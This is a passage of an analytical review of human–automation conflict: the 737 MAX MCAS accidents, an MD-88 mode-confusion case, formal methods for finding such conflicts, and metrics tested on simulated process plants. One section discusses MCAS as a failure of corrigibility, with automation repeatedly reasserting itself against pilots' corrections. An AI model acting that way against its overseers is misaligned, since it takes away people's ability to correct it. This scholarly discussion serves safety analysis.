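- The third, about 20 seconds after the second, didn't move the stabiliser at all. This suggests that the crew had by then cut the power to the trim motor.
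- The fourth came more than two and a half minutes later. The trim motor evidently had power again, because the stabiliser moved from 2.3 units to 1.0. The recording ended 23 seconds after this command began.

The crew thus seem to have found the remedy that had saved the aircraft from Denpasar. But the cut-out only stops the stabiliser from moving further, and theirs was still well nose-down, so one pilot or both had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the engines stayed at take-off thrust, and opposing the nose-down trim became harder and eventually impossible. The trim wheel also becomes harder to turn by hand as an aircraft flies faster. Restoring power to the trim motor lets the pilots use electric trim again, but it also lets MCAS move the stabiliser.

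Just before the end of the fourth command, the crew's average pull on the column fell from 100 lb to 78 lb (45 to 35 kg) over 3.5 seconds. In that time the nose went from slightly above the horizon to almost 8° below it. The crew then pulled with up to 110 lb (50 kg), but the nose kept dropping.

### What the crews knew

Investigators disagree about how much of this the Ethiopian crew should have been able to handle. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators said the probable cause was the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by the false reading. American officials objected that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's performance, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022). *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité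 par Ethiopian Airlines*, a page from the French investigation bureau BEA, lists inappropriate crew actions alongside the damaged sensor and the activation of MCAS.

The Ethiopian report also found that crews lacked documentation on MCAS. The NTSB called this misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every airline operating the MAX four months before the crash. The NTSB has a point about the documents, and the crew's situation differed from that of the Lion Air pilots. But a pilot whose airline has received the information may still be unable to recall and apply it within a minute or two, with the control column shaking and the ground close.

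Indonesia's investigators put more weight on what the designers had expected of pilots. They told the victims' families that the assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", The Jakarta Post reports. A pilot who knows the procedure for a runaway stabiliser might expect it to keep moving until someone stops it. MCAS stopped whenever the pilots pressed the trim switches and it then stayed inactive for five seconds, so each press may have seemed to solve the problem.

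### Which disagreement came first?

All three flights began with an observation conflict. The automation used an incorrect value for the angle of attack, while the sensor on the other side of the aircraft gave the correct one. MCAS would not have acted if the left sensor's reading had been correct. A correct reading would have made no difference at Nagoya, where the conflict was over goals.

The false reading triggered MCAS the first time, but the reset rule is why it was still acting after 20 reversals. Under this rule, a pilot's trim input ended one activation and started the wait for the next. The rule did not count the input as a sign that the reading might be wrong.

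The Lion Air pilots also misinterpreted what was happening. The first officer's instruments were more accurate than the captain's, and both men knew that the two sets disagreed. They treated the disagreement as an airspeed problem, which it partly was, and never identified the stabiliser's movement as a separate emergency.

Boeing's redesign addresses several of these causes separately. Boeing says that MCAS will now act only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and that the pilots will always be able to override its command with the control column. The first change makes a false reading less likely to trigger MCAS, and the other two limit the damage if one does. Boeing also claims that the conditions of the Lion Air accident can never recur, but its description of the changes is not enough on its own to support so strong a claim.

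### Resisting correction or acting on a false belief?

People who work on AI safety have read the MAX accidents in two ways.

One reading treats MCAS as a failure of corrigibility. A corrigible system cooperates when the people responsible for it try to correct, change or shut it down, even if its own objective gives it a reason to resist. Cruise control in a car does this in a small way, since touching the brake pedal switches it off. If the driver presses the accelerator instead, it returns to its set speed afterwards but never works against the driver's foot. MCAS, by contrast, kept reactivating after the pilots had reversed its action.

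This reading focuses on the right part of the design, the way MCAS handled the pilots' commands. It also explains why a better sensor would have solved only part of the problem. But MCAS had no incentive to keep itself running and did nothing to avoid being switched off. The cut-out switches worked immediately on the flight from Denpasar, and Boeing could rewrite the software afterwards without resistance. Corrigibility is also usually defined in terms of a system's developers, whereas the pilots were users. A closer comparison would be a system that checked each software update against its existing rules and rejected any that would change them.

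The corrigibility reading also makes the remedy sound easier than it was. A designer can't simply tell MCAS to give way when the pilot pulls, because a pilot pulling the nose too high was the very situation it was for. To be corrigible, it needed some way to distinguish a pilot who was causing the problem from one who was trying to correct it. (Switching off the autopilot, which some accounts suggest, would not have helped, because MCAS operated only when the autopilot was already off.)

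On the other reading, MCAS had the right goal but acted on false information. It was supposed to lower the nose when the angle of attack was too high, and the only data it had indicated that it was. If "aligned" means that a system is trying to do what people want, and "safe" means that it doesn't hurt anyone, then an aligned system can still be unsafe. People who hold this view call only MCAS itself aligned, and accept that the aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, did not do what anyone wanted.

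One could object that MCAS wasn't doing what its designers wanted, since they would have wanted it to ignore a false reading. The usual reply is that alignment means trying to do what people want, and that succeeding is much closer to safety. This reply is consistent, but it makes the claim that MCAS was aligned rather weak, because a car with failed brakes would also count as an aligned machine that kills people. Some researchers therefore treat good intentions and the competence to carry them out in unfamiliar conditions as separate requirements, and a system needs both to behave well.

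The false-belief explanation correctly identifies where the conflict began, and it shows why we shouldn't assume that a good objective is enough. But it makes the accidents look like bad luck. The sensor readings were false on three flights within five months, and the designers chose to have the system act on one sensor when the aircraft carried two. The rule for starting again after five seconds was also a design decision, not a belief.

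The two interpretations are compatible if a system can use its operator's corrections as evidence about the world. Suppose a designer puts the odds that a sensor reading is false at 1 to 10,000, and thinks a pilot is ten times as likely to reverse a mistaken command as a correct one. Each reversal then multiplies the odds by ten, so after four of them the reading is as likely to be false as true. These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the evidence by assuming that each reversal is independent. A pilot who has misunderstood the situation will keep reversing correct commands for the same reason.

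### Operators who persist when the machine is right

Some experimental evidence suggests that people do this. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) had 13 French defence staff, all of whom had operated robots before, control a real ground robot from a closed room. The robot drove itself to a search area and looked for a target, a metal panel with a short message on each side. The participant then took over with a joystick to read the messages, which required bringing the robot's camera within a metre and a half of the panel.

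While the participant was doing this, the experimenters triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to drive itself back to base. On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a message beneath it, the display of the robot's mode flashed twice, and the current mission stage changed to "Back to base". Any movement of the joystick still overrode the robot, but only until the participant let go of it.

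The participants had been well prepared. The researchers had told them that the battery might run low, how the screen would look if it did, and that they should then let the robot return immediately. Each had practised the situation once.

Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept trying to read the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away, and they took over again to bring it back. They later said that its behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen, although they had about 50 seconds to do so. The other four noticed quickly and let the robot go.

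Psychologists call this perseveration, which means continuing with an activity after the reason for it has gone. Dehais and colleagues suggest that commitment to the task may explain it, since people find it harder to drop a goal the longer and harder they have worked towards it. Heart rate and eye movements differed between the two groups during the conflict:

| | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
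|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats per minute | 3.2 beats per minute |
| Viewing time spent on the video picture | 95% | 82% |
| Screen areas looked at, out of nine | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Looked at the battery icon | None | All |

The nine who persisted also moved their eyes between areas of the screen less often than earlier in the mission, while the other four did so more often. The less frequent switching looks like the attentional tunnelling that researchers have seen in flight simulators.

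The evidence that the conflict caused it is weaker than it might seem from the table. Dehais and colleagues ran no statistical tests between the groups because one had only four people. They instead compared the nine with themselves at earlier stages of the mission. The conflict always came last, after a shift to manual control that would probably have raised their heart rates and drawn their eyes to the video anyway. No group did the same task without the low-battery event, so the effect of the conflict is hard to separate from that of a demanding task.

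The direction of cause is also uncertain. The four who noticed had looked at more of the screen from the beginning and had lower heart rates before the conflict. The conflict may have narrowed the others' attention, but narrow attention may equally have made them miss the alert and so prolonged the conflict. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that they tested only one kind of event. They planned to repeat the experiment with more people and more kinds of conflict.

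Even so, it is a counterexample to the idea that automation should always yield to a persistent operator. The robot was right to return because its battery was low, and the nine people overriding it did not know why it was leaving. On flight 610, by contrast, the captain was right to keep reversing MCAS, which was acting on a false reading. A controller that only counted its operator's overrides would get the same signal in both cases.

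## Can conflicts be found before a system is used?

Designers can find many conflicts before a system is used, but no method guarantees that they have found them all. In several methods, an analyst describes the machine's behaviour as a set of states and the events that move it between them, then describes what the operator knows or does in the same form. A computer runs the two descriptions together and searches for a point where they no longer match.

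The usual alternative is to put pilots in a simulator and see what goes wrong. This tests real people, but each flight follows only one of the very many paths through the system. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial test of the real system. He recommends adding the search to simulator trials, since it may find some problems earlier and more cheaply.

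### "Oops, it didn't arm"

At least three groups of researchers have analysed the same MD-88 case, in which a pilot's change of climb mode made the aircraft miss its target altitude. The case comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer published an account of the case in 1995.

The MD-88's autopilot can climb at a constant vertical speed or a constant airspeed, and neither mode has an upper limit. A separate function called altitude capture, when armed, makes the autopilot stop the climb at the altitude the crew have entered. Close to that altitude, the autopilot changes to a levelling-off mode, which flies a smooth curve onto the target, and then to altitude hold. When the levelling-off mode starts, the autopilot disarms capture, because the new mode has taken over the task of stopping the climb.

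The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000.

| Event | Climb mode afterwards | Capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Captain enters 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Armed |
| Passing 4,000 feet, captain presses the airspeed button | Airspeed | Armed |
| Three seconds later, autopilot begins to level off | Levelling-off | Not armed |
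| A tenth of a second later, captain turns the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Not armed |
| Aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Vertical speed | Not armed |

The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

Altitude capture had armed, but the autopilot disarmed it when it began to level off. The captain then turned the wheel, which cancelled the levelling-off mode too, so nothing was left to stop the climb. Four seconds earlier, the same turn would only have changed how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet.

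Nobody can read a display and react in a tenth of a second, so the captain's hand was probably already moving when the mode changed. After that, the only sign that the aircraft would not level off was a blank window where "ALT" had been. At 4,000 feet per minute, the crew had roughly 15 seconds to notice it.

### A transition that can no longer fire

A Petri net is a diagram of a system's conditions and the events that change them. Circles called places stand for the conditions, and a dot called a token in a place means that the condition holds. Bars called transitions stand for the events. A transition fires when its event occurs and every place leading into it has enough tokens. If M(p) is the number of tokens in place p, firing transition t changes it to

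M′(p) = M(p) − in(p, t) + out(p, t)

where in(p, t) is the number of tokens that t takes from the place and out(p, t) is the number it adds. A transition is dead if it can never fire again.

In Pizziol and colleagues' Petri net of the MD-88 case, the aircraft's arrival at the target altitude should fire a transition to altitude hold. That transition needs a token in either "capture armed" or "levelling-off mode". Entering 5,000 feet as the target puts a token in "capture armed", and the autopilot moves it to "levelling-off mode" when the aircraft gets close. When the captain turns the wheel, the token is removed. The aircraft then reaches 5,000 feet, but the transition can't fire, and the autopilot's side of the net is stuck until the pilot acts.

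The researchers look for dead transitions because a computer can find them without any information about what the places mean. In the Ressac drone case, the net ends with a token in "phase 2" on the software's side and one in "phase 1" on the team's side. A person sees at once that these disagree, but in the mathematics they are two unrelated places. To detect such conflicts directly, an analyst would have to list every combination of places that amounts to a disagreement, which Pizziol and colleagues consider hardly possible.

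This shortcut can miss a conflict in which both parties can go on acting, as the crew and the autopilots did at Nagoya, because such a conflict need not leave any transition dead.

Hidden transitions explain how the block arises. Suppose the pilot's and the autopilot's tokens for a device are both in state S1, and the next step in their procedure requires both to be there. If the autopilot's token moves to S2 without the pilot finding out, the pilot's token stays in S1 and the next step cannot occur. In their later paper, Pizziol and colleagues call a transition hidden if the pilot gets no feedback about it and unseen if the pilot misses the feedback. The MD-88's transition was unseen rather than hidden, because two windows on the display changed.

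One of the two repairs suggested for Ressac is to share the decision. On the MD-88, this would mean that the autopilot had to wait for the crew's consent before levelling off, which would give a busy crew another task and another way to miss an altitude. Some transitions can't be shared. An autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves its permitted speed range, because it has no control law for flying there.

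The other repair is to inform the crew, which the MD-88 already did to some extent. Pizziol and colleagues propose a "pseudo-firing" to represent a message that may not get through. It leaves the pilot's token in several places at once, because the pilot may have registered the change, missed it or misread it, and the analysis has to allow for all three.

They tested the method on an autopilot of their own design. Their net contained three transitions that were certain to lead to a block, and these became the three events in the simulator experiment with ten general aviation pilots. The results table in their paper gives these counts:

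| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced the conflict | Detected it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed, to avoid going too fast | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The three transitions look equally serious in the net, but they differed a good deal in the simulator. All ten pilots noticed the disconnection, even though the overspeed alarm had silenced the alarm for it. They were close to their target altitude and watching the altimeter. Half of them still took more than 18 seconds to get the aircraft under control, although they only had to press the autopilot button.

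The three events always came in the same order and at different levels of workload, so the comparison between them is rough. The experiment supports the claim that these transitions cause conflicts. But the pilots faced only situations chosen using the net, so the experiment can't show how many conflicts the net missed. Pizziol and colleagues don't claim that the net finds them all.

### Adding the pilot's beliefs

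Rushby analyses the MD-88 case by model checking, in which a program tests whether a condition holds in every state that a system can reach. He describes the autopilot with only two variables: the climb mode, which has four possible values, and whether capture is armed.

He adds a third variable for the pilot's belief that the aircraft will stop at the target altitude. The imagined pilot has a simple and sensible picture of the autopilot. The climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. This picture leaves out the levelling-off mode, which is harmless as long as the pilot's predictions come out right. Rushby states that requirement as a condition:

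the pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed or the autopilot is in levelling-off mode)

The equals sign means that both sides must be true or both must be false. A program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") then tried different orders of six events, which were four pilot actions plus the aircraft getting near the target and reaching it. In 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, it found a sequence that broke the condition: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the target, and the pilot then selects vertical speed.

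Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the same problem in 1997. They wrote a formal description of the autopilot and examined it by hand for features that tend to confuse operators, such as mode changes the pilot doesn't command. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target. Rushby put this repair into his model and ran the search again, then repaired the next problem it found, and so on:

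| Version of the autopilot | Sequence that causes a disagreement | Pilot expects | Autopilot will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, get near the target, select vertical speed | A stop at the target | Climb without limit |
| Capture stays armed until the target, but altitude hold cancels it | Arm capture, press altitude hold | Capture still armed | Ignore the target if the climb resumes |
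| Altitude hold no longer cancels capture | Arm capture, get near the target, press the capture button again | Capture cancelled | Level off anyway |
| Capture button has no effect during levelling-off | None found | | |

The second row is the most useful result, because two experts had examined the design by hand and had not reported the problem. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with the designers' other goals, so they would probably not have been very surprised. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat the search after every repair.

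The result in the last row may not hold for a real pilot. Rushby made the capture button ineffective by blocking the whole event, including its effect on the pilot's belief. The pilot in his model therefore either doesn't press the button at that point or knows that pressing it does nothing. A real pilot might press it, assume it had worked, and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off. Rushby says the best solution isn't obvious and that he chose this one for simplicity. He also doesn't know how closely his description matches a real MD-88.

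Model checking can also test displays. Rushby adds an event in which the pilot's belief flips at random, to represent a pilot misremembering whether capture is armed. This produces numerous errors. He then adds a light that comes on whenever capture is armed, and has the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief now matches the machine's state after each action, provided the pilot never forgets to check the light.

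Rushby suggests several other uses. One is to check what a pilot believes about one aircraft against the behaviour of another, so that instructors know what to stress when the pilot changes aircraft type. That might have helped the captain at Nagoya, if he did expect an Airbus autopilot to respond like a Boeing 747's.

### Is the display good enough for the task?

An operator rarely needs to know everything about a machine. Suppose a condition determines which of two routes the machine takes from start to finish. An operator who only needs the machine to reach the finish can ignore the condition. But if the task requires one particular route, the display has to show the condition beforehand, and the operator has to know what it means.

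Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, turn this into a test of whether a display and a user model, meaning what the operator knows about the machine's responses, are sufficient for a given task. They combine the machine and the user model into one system whose states are pairs (q, p), where q is the machine's actual state and p is the state the operator takes it to be in. Whenever the machine moves from q to q′, the operator's estimate moves from p to p′ according to what the operator perceives. Several different events may look the same to the operator, and some may be invisible. The display and user model have to meet two conditions:

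- **No blocking.** Whenever the machine makes a change that the operator can perceive, the user model has a corresponding change. If it doesn't, the user model is wrong.
- **No ambiguity.** The same pair of states and the same perceived event never lead to two outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the task. If they do, the user model is too coarse.

They applied the test to the autopilot of a modern airliner, which they don't name. They had worked out its behaviour in a long series of simulator flights, and they took the user model from the manufacturer's training manuals. The task was to know at all times whether the aircraft would level off at the altitude the crew had set.

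The display and manual failed the test because the autopilot's response to a new target altitude can depend on an altitude that no display shows. This autopilot begins to level off when the remaining climb equals v²/2a, where v is the vertical speed and a is the vertical acceleration of the manoeuvre. If a is 0.05 g, for example, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute begins to level off about 345 feet below its target, and one climbing at 4,000 feet per minute begins about 1,380 feet below. If the pilots enter a new altitude during levelling-off, the autopilot's response depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one where levelling-off began.

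Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute. It began levelling off at 9,655 feet and has now reached 9,850 when the pilots enter a lower altitude:

| New altitude | Outcome according to the manual | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9,700 feet | Climb without limit | Autopilot captures 9,700 feet |
| 9,600 feet | Climb without limit | Climb without limit |

The pilots do the same thing in both cases and can't tell from the display which outcome will follow. The manual's rule is at least cautious, since pilots who rely on it will never expect a capture that doesn't happen.

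Degani and colleagues support their analysis with an airline pilot's report to NASA's confidential reporting system. The aircraft was levelling off at 27,000 feet when air traffic control told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered the new altitude, which cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. At that rate, they had been above 27,000 feet for about five minutes.

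The incident shows how easily a crew can miss a cancelled capture, but it is weaker evidence for the flaw found in the test. The new altitude was far below the point where levelling-off began, so the manual's rule was correct in this case. The crew either didn't know the rule or didn't think of it.

The same reasoning can help design a display. The designer first groups the states that are equivalent for the task, then splits a group only if the same button can have different consequences within it. In one of Degani and colleagues' examples, a machine has three safe states and one dangerous one. The operator has to distinguish the first safe state from the other two, but doesn't need to tell those two apart. The resulting display contains enough information for the task without showing every state of the machine.

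### What the methods assume about people

Pizziol and colleagues' nets rest partly on assumptions about pilots, although they object that Rushby has to guess at pilots' beliefs while their own nets record what pilots actually do. They assume that pilots know the autopilot's logic, are aware of their own actions, and correctly understand any feedback they perceive. An analyst must also predict which feedback pilots will miss. When their autopilot climbed to avoid an overspeed, the new vertical speed appeared in red on the pilot's main display. Pizziol and colleagues assumed that pilots wouldn't notice it, and most of them didn't.

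Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, start from the operator's behaviour instead. The model that the computer checks includes task analyses, which are human factors engineers' descriptions of what operators do or should do.

| Method | What the analyst writes down about the person | What counts as a problem |
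|---|---|---|
| Petri nets (Pizziol and colleagues) | Actions, and which changes the person perceives | A transition that can no longer fire |
| Model checking with beliefs (Rushby) | A simplified picture of the machine | The picture and the machine disagree |
| Display test (Degani and colleagues) | The training manual's picture, and what the display shows | The person can't predict an outcome that matters |
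| Task models (Bolton and colleagues) | The steps of the task | The steps can lead to an unsafe state |

Even a rough guess about what the operator believes can be useful. If an analyst takes the pilot's beliefs from the training manual and finds a mismatch, other pilots who learned from the same manual may well run into it. The approach is less helpful when people know the right answer but don't use it, like the pilots in the simulator experiment who missed the climb. Checking their beliefs against the autopilot would have found no mismatch. Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't cover problems of recall or attention.

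### Hazard analysis with STPA

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes her System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller sends control actions to the process below it and receives feedback from it.

For each control action, they ask when it would be hazardous for the controller to:

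- leave it out
- give it at all
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or keep it up for too long

The last step is to look for causes. An important one is a flaw in a controller's process model, which is its picture of the process it is controlling. The pilot and the autopilot are both controllers, so analysts examine the process models of both. For the MD-88, one line of the analysis might look like this:

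| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Aircraft leaves its assigned altitude and comes too close to another |
| Control action | Pilot selects vertical speed |
| When it is hazardous | While the autopilot is levelling off, because it cancels the stop |
| Possible cause in the pilot's process model | Pilot believes that the selection affects only the rate of climb |
| Possible cause in the autopilot's process model | Autopilot keeps no record that the crew still want to stop at 5,000 feet |
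| Weak feedback | A window goes blank |
| Requirement | Selecting a climb mode must not cancel the target altitude |

No entry in this table involves a failure, whereas older methods tend to start from failures. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, while failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the ways each component could fail. Either method could miss an accident like the one at Warsaw, where every component worked as its designers had specified.

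Comparisons of STPA with these methods have had mixed results. In *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2014), Ishimatsu, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft that already had a fault tree analysis. They report that STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault trees, as well as causes the trees had missed. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a collision-avoidance system for cars. The results were broadly similar, and both methods found almost all the types of hazard. Leveson invented STPA, so the second comparison is probably more independent. Neither comparison measured whether finding more causes leads to fewer accidents.

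One advantage of STPA is that a controller can be an organisation, which would be hard to represent in a Petri net of an autopilot. For example, an analyst could treat the optional service bulletin that Airbus issued before the Nagoya accident as a control action that was too weak and too late, and look for the reasons in what Airbus and China Airlines each believed about the risk.

However, STPA does not involve an exhaustive search. Analysts have to think of the hazardous combinations themselves, and a requirement that seems right may create a new conflict, as Leveson and Palmer's repair did. It therefore makes sense to use STPA to decide which interactions matter and then run a model checker on the proposed solutions.

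### How far the search can go

Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 states. A real system has far more, because every additional on-off variable can double the number of states. Twenty such variables allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. Quantities such as altitude add even more, since they can take any number of values.

Analysts usually simplify the model by leaving out detail. Rushby found the MD-88 problem with a model that recorded only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, at it, or neither, rather than its altitude in feet. The model also allowed impossible sequences, such as reaching the target before getting near it. Allowing them is safe for problems of this kind, because if a model with extra sequences contains no conflict, a more realistic one that allows only some of those sequences won't contain one either. The simplification occasionally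 causes a false alarm, which the analyst removes by adding detail.

Simplifying becomes harder when the system is larger. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, tried to verify a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves painkillers. Their first models, which let the user do anything at any time, were too big for the model checker, so they had to cut them down. Replacing the unrestricted user with one who followed the normal programming steps made the models less complex, but the checks took longer. The analysis also no longer covered users who depart from those steps, who are a large part of the reason for doing such an analysis.

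Some conflicts depend on quantities and timing that the simplified models used in model checking leave out. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combines model checking with a simulation of the pilot and the automation. The simulation shows how a situation develops over time, but only for the cases someone chooses to run.

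Wen's broader objection to the Petri net work is that its conflict scenario is too narrow to extend to general applications. This can be answered fairly well, because the pattern that Pizziol and colleagues look for isn't specific to aircraft. In it, one party changes state, the other doesn't find out, and a later step becomes impossible. The pattern fits an airliner's autopilot and a drone's plan equally well, and the researchers used it to correctly identify three troublesome events in an autopilot that they had not yet tested on anyone. *Toward a Petri Net Based Approach to Support Risk Analysis of Dissonances*, by other researchers, uses the same notation for conflicts of knowledge between people and machines more generally, including situations where opposite goals can both be achieved.

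The reply is weaker for the plants that Wen studies. Petri nets of this kind describe changes that happen in steps, such as a mode switching on. When sand builds up on the level sensor in an oil tank, the operator's value and the controller's drift apart gradually, and there may be no single moment when one of them changes state. An analyst could add a transition that fires once the two values differ by, say, 10 centimetres, but the net can't supply that number, so someone has to decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

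## Can the size and the risk of a conflict be measured?

Engineers can measure the size of a conflict when both sides of it are numbers, such as two readings of the same oil level. Measuring its risk is much harder. Wen developed the most advanced method with Faisal Khan and other process engineers in papers from 2022 and 2023, which became chapters of the thesis. They have tried it only in computer simulations where a second controller stands in for the operator. Several of the formulas also give odd numerical results.

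### Three differences and their distances

Wen's definition of conflict covers observation, interpretation and action, so the method has a variable for each. Below, A stands for the automation and H for the human operator.

The observation difference is the automation's reading minus the operator's, x_A − x_H. If the sensor gives an oil level of 0.56 metres and the operator reads 0.51, the difference is 0.05 metres. The action difference is the automation's action minus the operator's, u_A − u_H. If the controller would set a valve to 40% open and the operator would set it to 60%, the difference is −20 percentage points.

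Wen represents an interpretation numerically, as a list with a 1 for the chosen explanation and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose the possible explanations for a high reading are a real rise, a dirty sensor and a cyberattack. A controller that treats the rise as real has the list (1, 0, 0), and an operator who suspects dirt has (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the operator's list from the controller's gives the interpretation difference, y_A − y_H, which here is (1, −1, 0). If both choose the same explanation, the difference contains only zeros.

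In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen reduces each difference to a single distance, d:

| Difference | Distance |
|---|---|
| Observation | Absolute value of x_A − x_H, or √Σ(x_A − x_H)² if there are several quantities |
| Interpretation | Cross-entropy, −Σ p_A log p_H, where p_A and p_H are the probabilities each side gives to the explanations |
| Action | √Σ(u_A − u_H)² |

In machine learning, cross-entropy measures how badly a program's predictions fit the right answers. As a measure of conflict, it is large when the operator thinks the automation's preferred explanation is unlikely.

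In the thesis, an observation conflict exists only when two readings differ by more than σ, the standard deviation of the quantity in normal operation. For actions, Wen multiplies this limit by how strongly the response depends on the reading. If σ is 1 centimetre and the valve setting changes by two percentage points per centimetre, the limit for actions is two percentage points.

This derivation assumes that the operator and the controller use the same rule to get from a reading to an action. They would then always act alike when their readings match, so the derivation excludes goal conflicts like the one at Nagoya. One can still calculate the action difference in such a conflict, but the limit no longer has a clear justification.

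### Growing and shrinking conflicts

Wen uses the rate of change of the difference, d′, to tell whether a conflict is growing. Above the upper limit, a conflict grows if d′ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Below the lower limit, the signs are reversed. Wen smooths the data first because noise makes d′ fluctuate. An intervention has worked if a conflict that was growing or steady starts to shrink.

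This test is simple and useful for a sensor that drifts from the true value. But a conflict can become more dangerous without the difference growing. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS acted on a reading that was 21° too high. If that error was constant, the observation conflict would count as steady under this test, even while the stabiliser moved further nose-down.

### The oil and gas separator

Wen's main example is the simulated tank whose operator flushed sand out of the level sensor. The tank is one metre high, and the controller adjusts a valve to keep the oil level at 0.5 metres. It gets the level from a pressure sensor, while the operator reads it from a gauge on the tank and can move the same valve. Here σ is 1 centimetre.

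The flushing ended a conflict over observation alone. In two later episodes, the conflict reaches the valve:

- **From 1,200 seconds**, the sensor reading falls too far. After an alarm at 1,300 seconds, the controller opens the valve and the operator tries to hold it back. At 1,600 seconds the operator discovers that the sensor is wrong and resets it.
- **From 2,000 seconds**, the sensor reading rises while the operator sees the level falling. The alarm comes at 2,060 seconds. The controller closes the valve and the operator opens it, until at 2,500 seconds the valve breaks and opens fully. The tank overflows 20 seconds later.

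Wen calculates the risk of the last episode as probability times severity, R = P × S. The probability comes from the normal distribution, rescaled to be 0 at a difference of σ and approach 1 for large differences. The severity comes from the probability through an inverse beta distribution. With the parameters Wen chose, this amounts to S = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10). The thesis gives these values:

| Time (seconds) | Difference (metres) | Sensor reading (metres) | Probability | Severity | Risk |
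|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,030 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2,060 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,080 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference passed its limit about 30 seconds before the controller's alarm, which supports Wen's claim that it can give earlier warning than an ordinary fault alarm.

Wen also concludes from the steep rise in risk that the operator did not have enough time to respond, but the simulation doesn't support this. The valve broke 440 seconds after the alarm, and in the earlier episodes the operator had found a remedy within 200 and 300 seconds. The risk rises steeply because, in the formula, both probability and severity depend on the size of the difference relative to σ. Neither depends on how much room is left in the tank or on the consequences of an overflow. A difference of 5 centimetres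 therefore has a severity of 0.77 even though the oil is still about half a metre from the top.

After the valve broke, the oil filled the tank and the difference between the readings fell to zero. Wen notes that this drop did not mean the conflict was being resolved. A monitor that relied on the difference would have shown the conflict disappearing as the oil spilled.

### The simulated operator

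No person took part in these simulations. The automation is a PID controller, a common type that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The "operator" is a simpler controller that responds only to the current error. In a later simulation of the same tank, Wen represents a human mistake by subtracting 0.2 metres from the operator's readings for ten seconds, and a misunderstanding by making the operator's controller respond five times as strongly.

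Wen scripted the rest of the scenario too, including the broken valve, so the simulation shows how to calculate the measures but not how operators behave in such conflicts.

The simulated operator's reading is also available at every moment, whereas a real operator glances at a gauge now and then and usually doesn't report the result. Engineers could substitute the reading from a second electronic gauge, but they would then be comparing two sensors. That is a standard way to detect a faulty sensor, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had looked at the gauge or believed it.

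### Simulated cyberattacks

Wen also simulated five cyberattacks on a chemical reactor. Its controller regulated the concentration of a chemical by changing the coolant temperature. It used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the process and keeps within set limits.

The controller could withstand two of the attacks for a while. When the attacker added a slowly growing error to the sensor reading, the controller kept adjusting the coolant until the coolant reached its temperature limit, 320 seconds after the attack began. When the attacker added a growing error to the coolant command instead, the concentration stayed normal for 230 seconds. The controller had no such defence against a changed target, a blocked control signal or repeated delays of 100 seconds. When the attacker changed the target, the controller steered the reactor to the new value.

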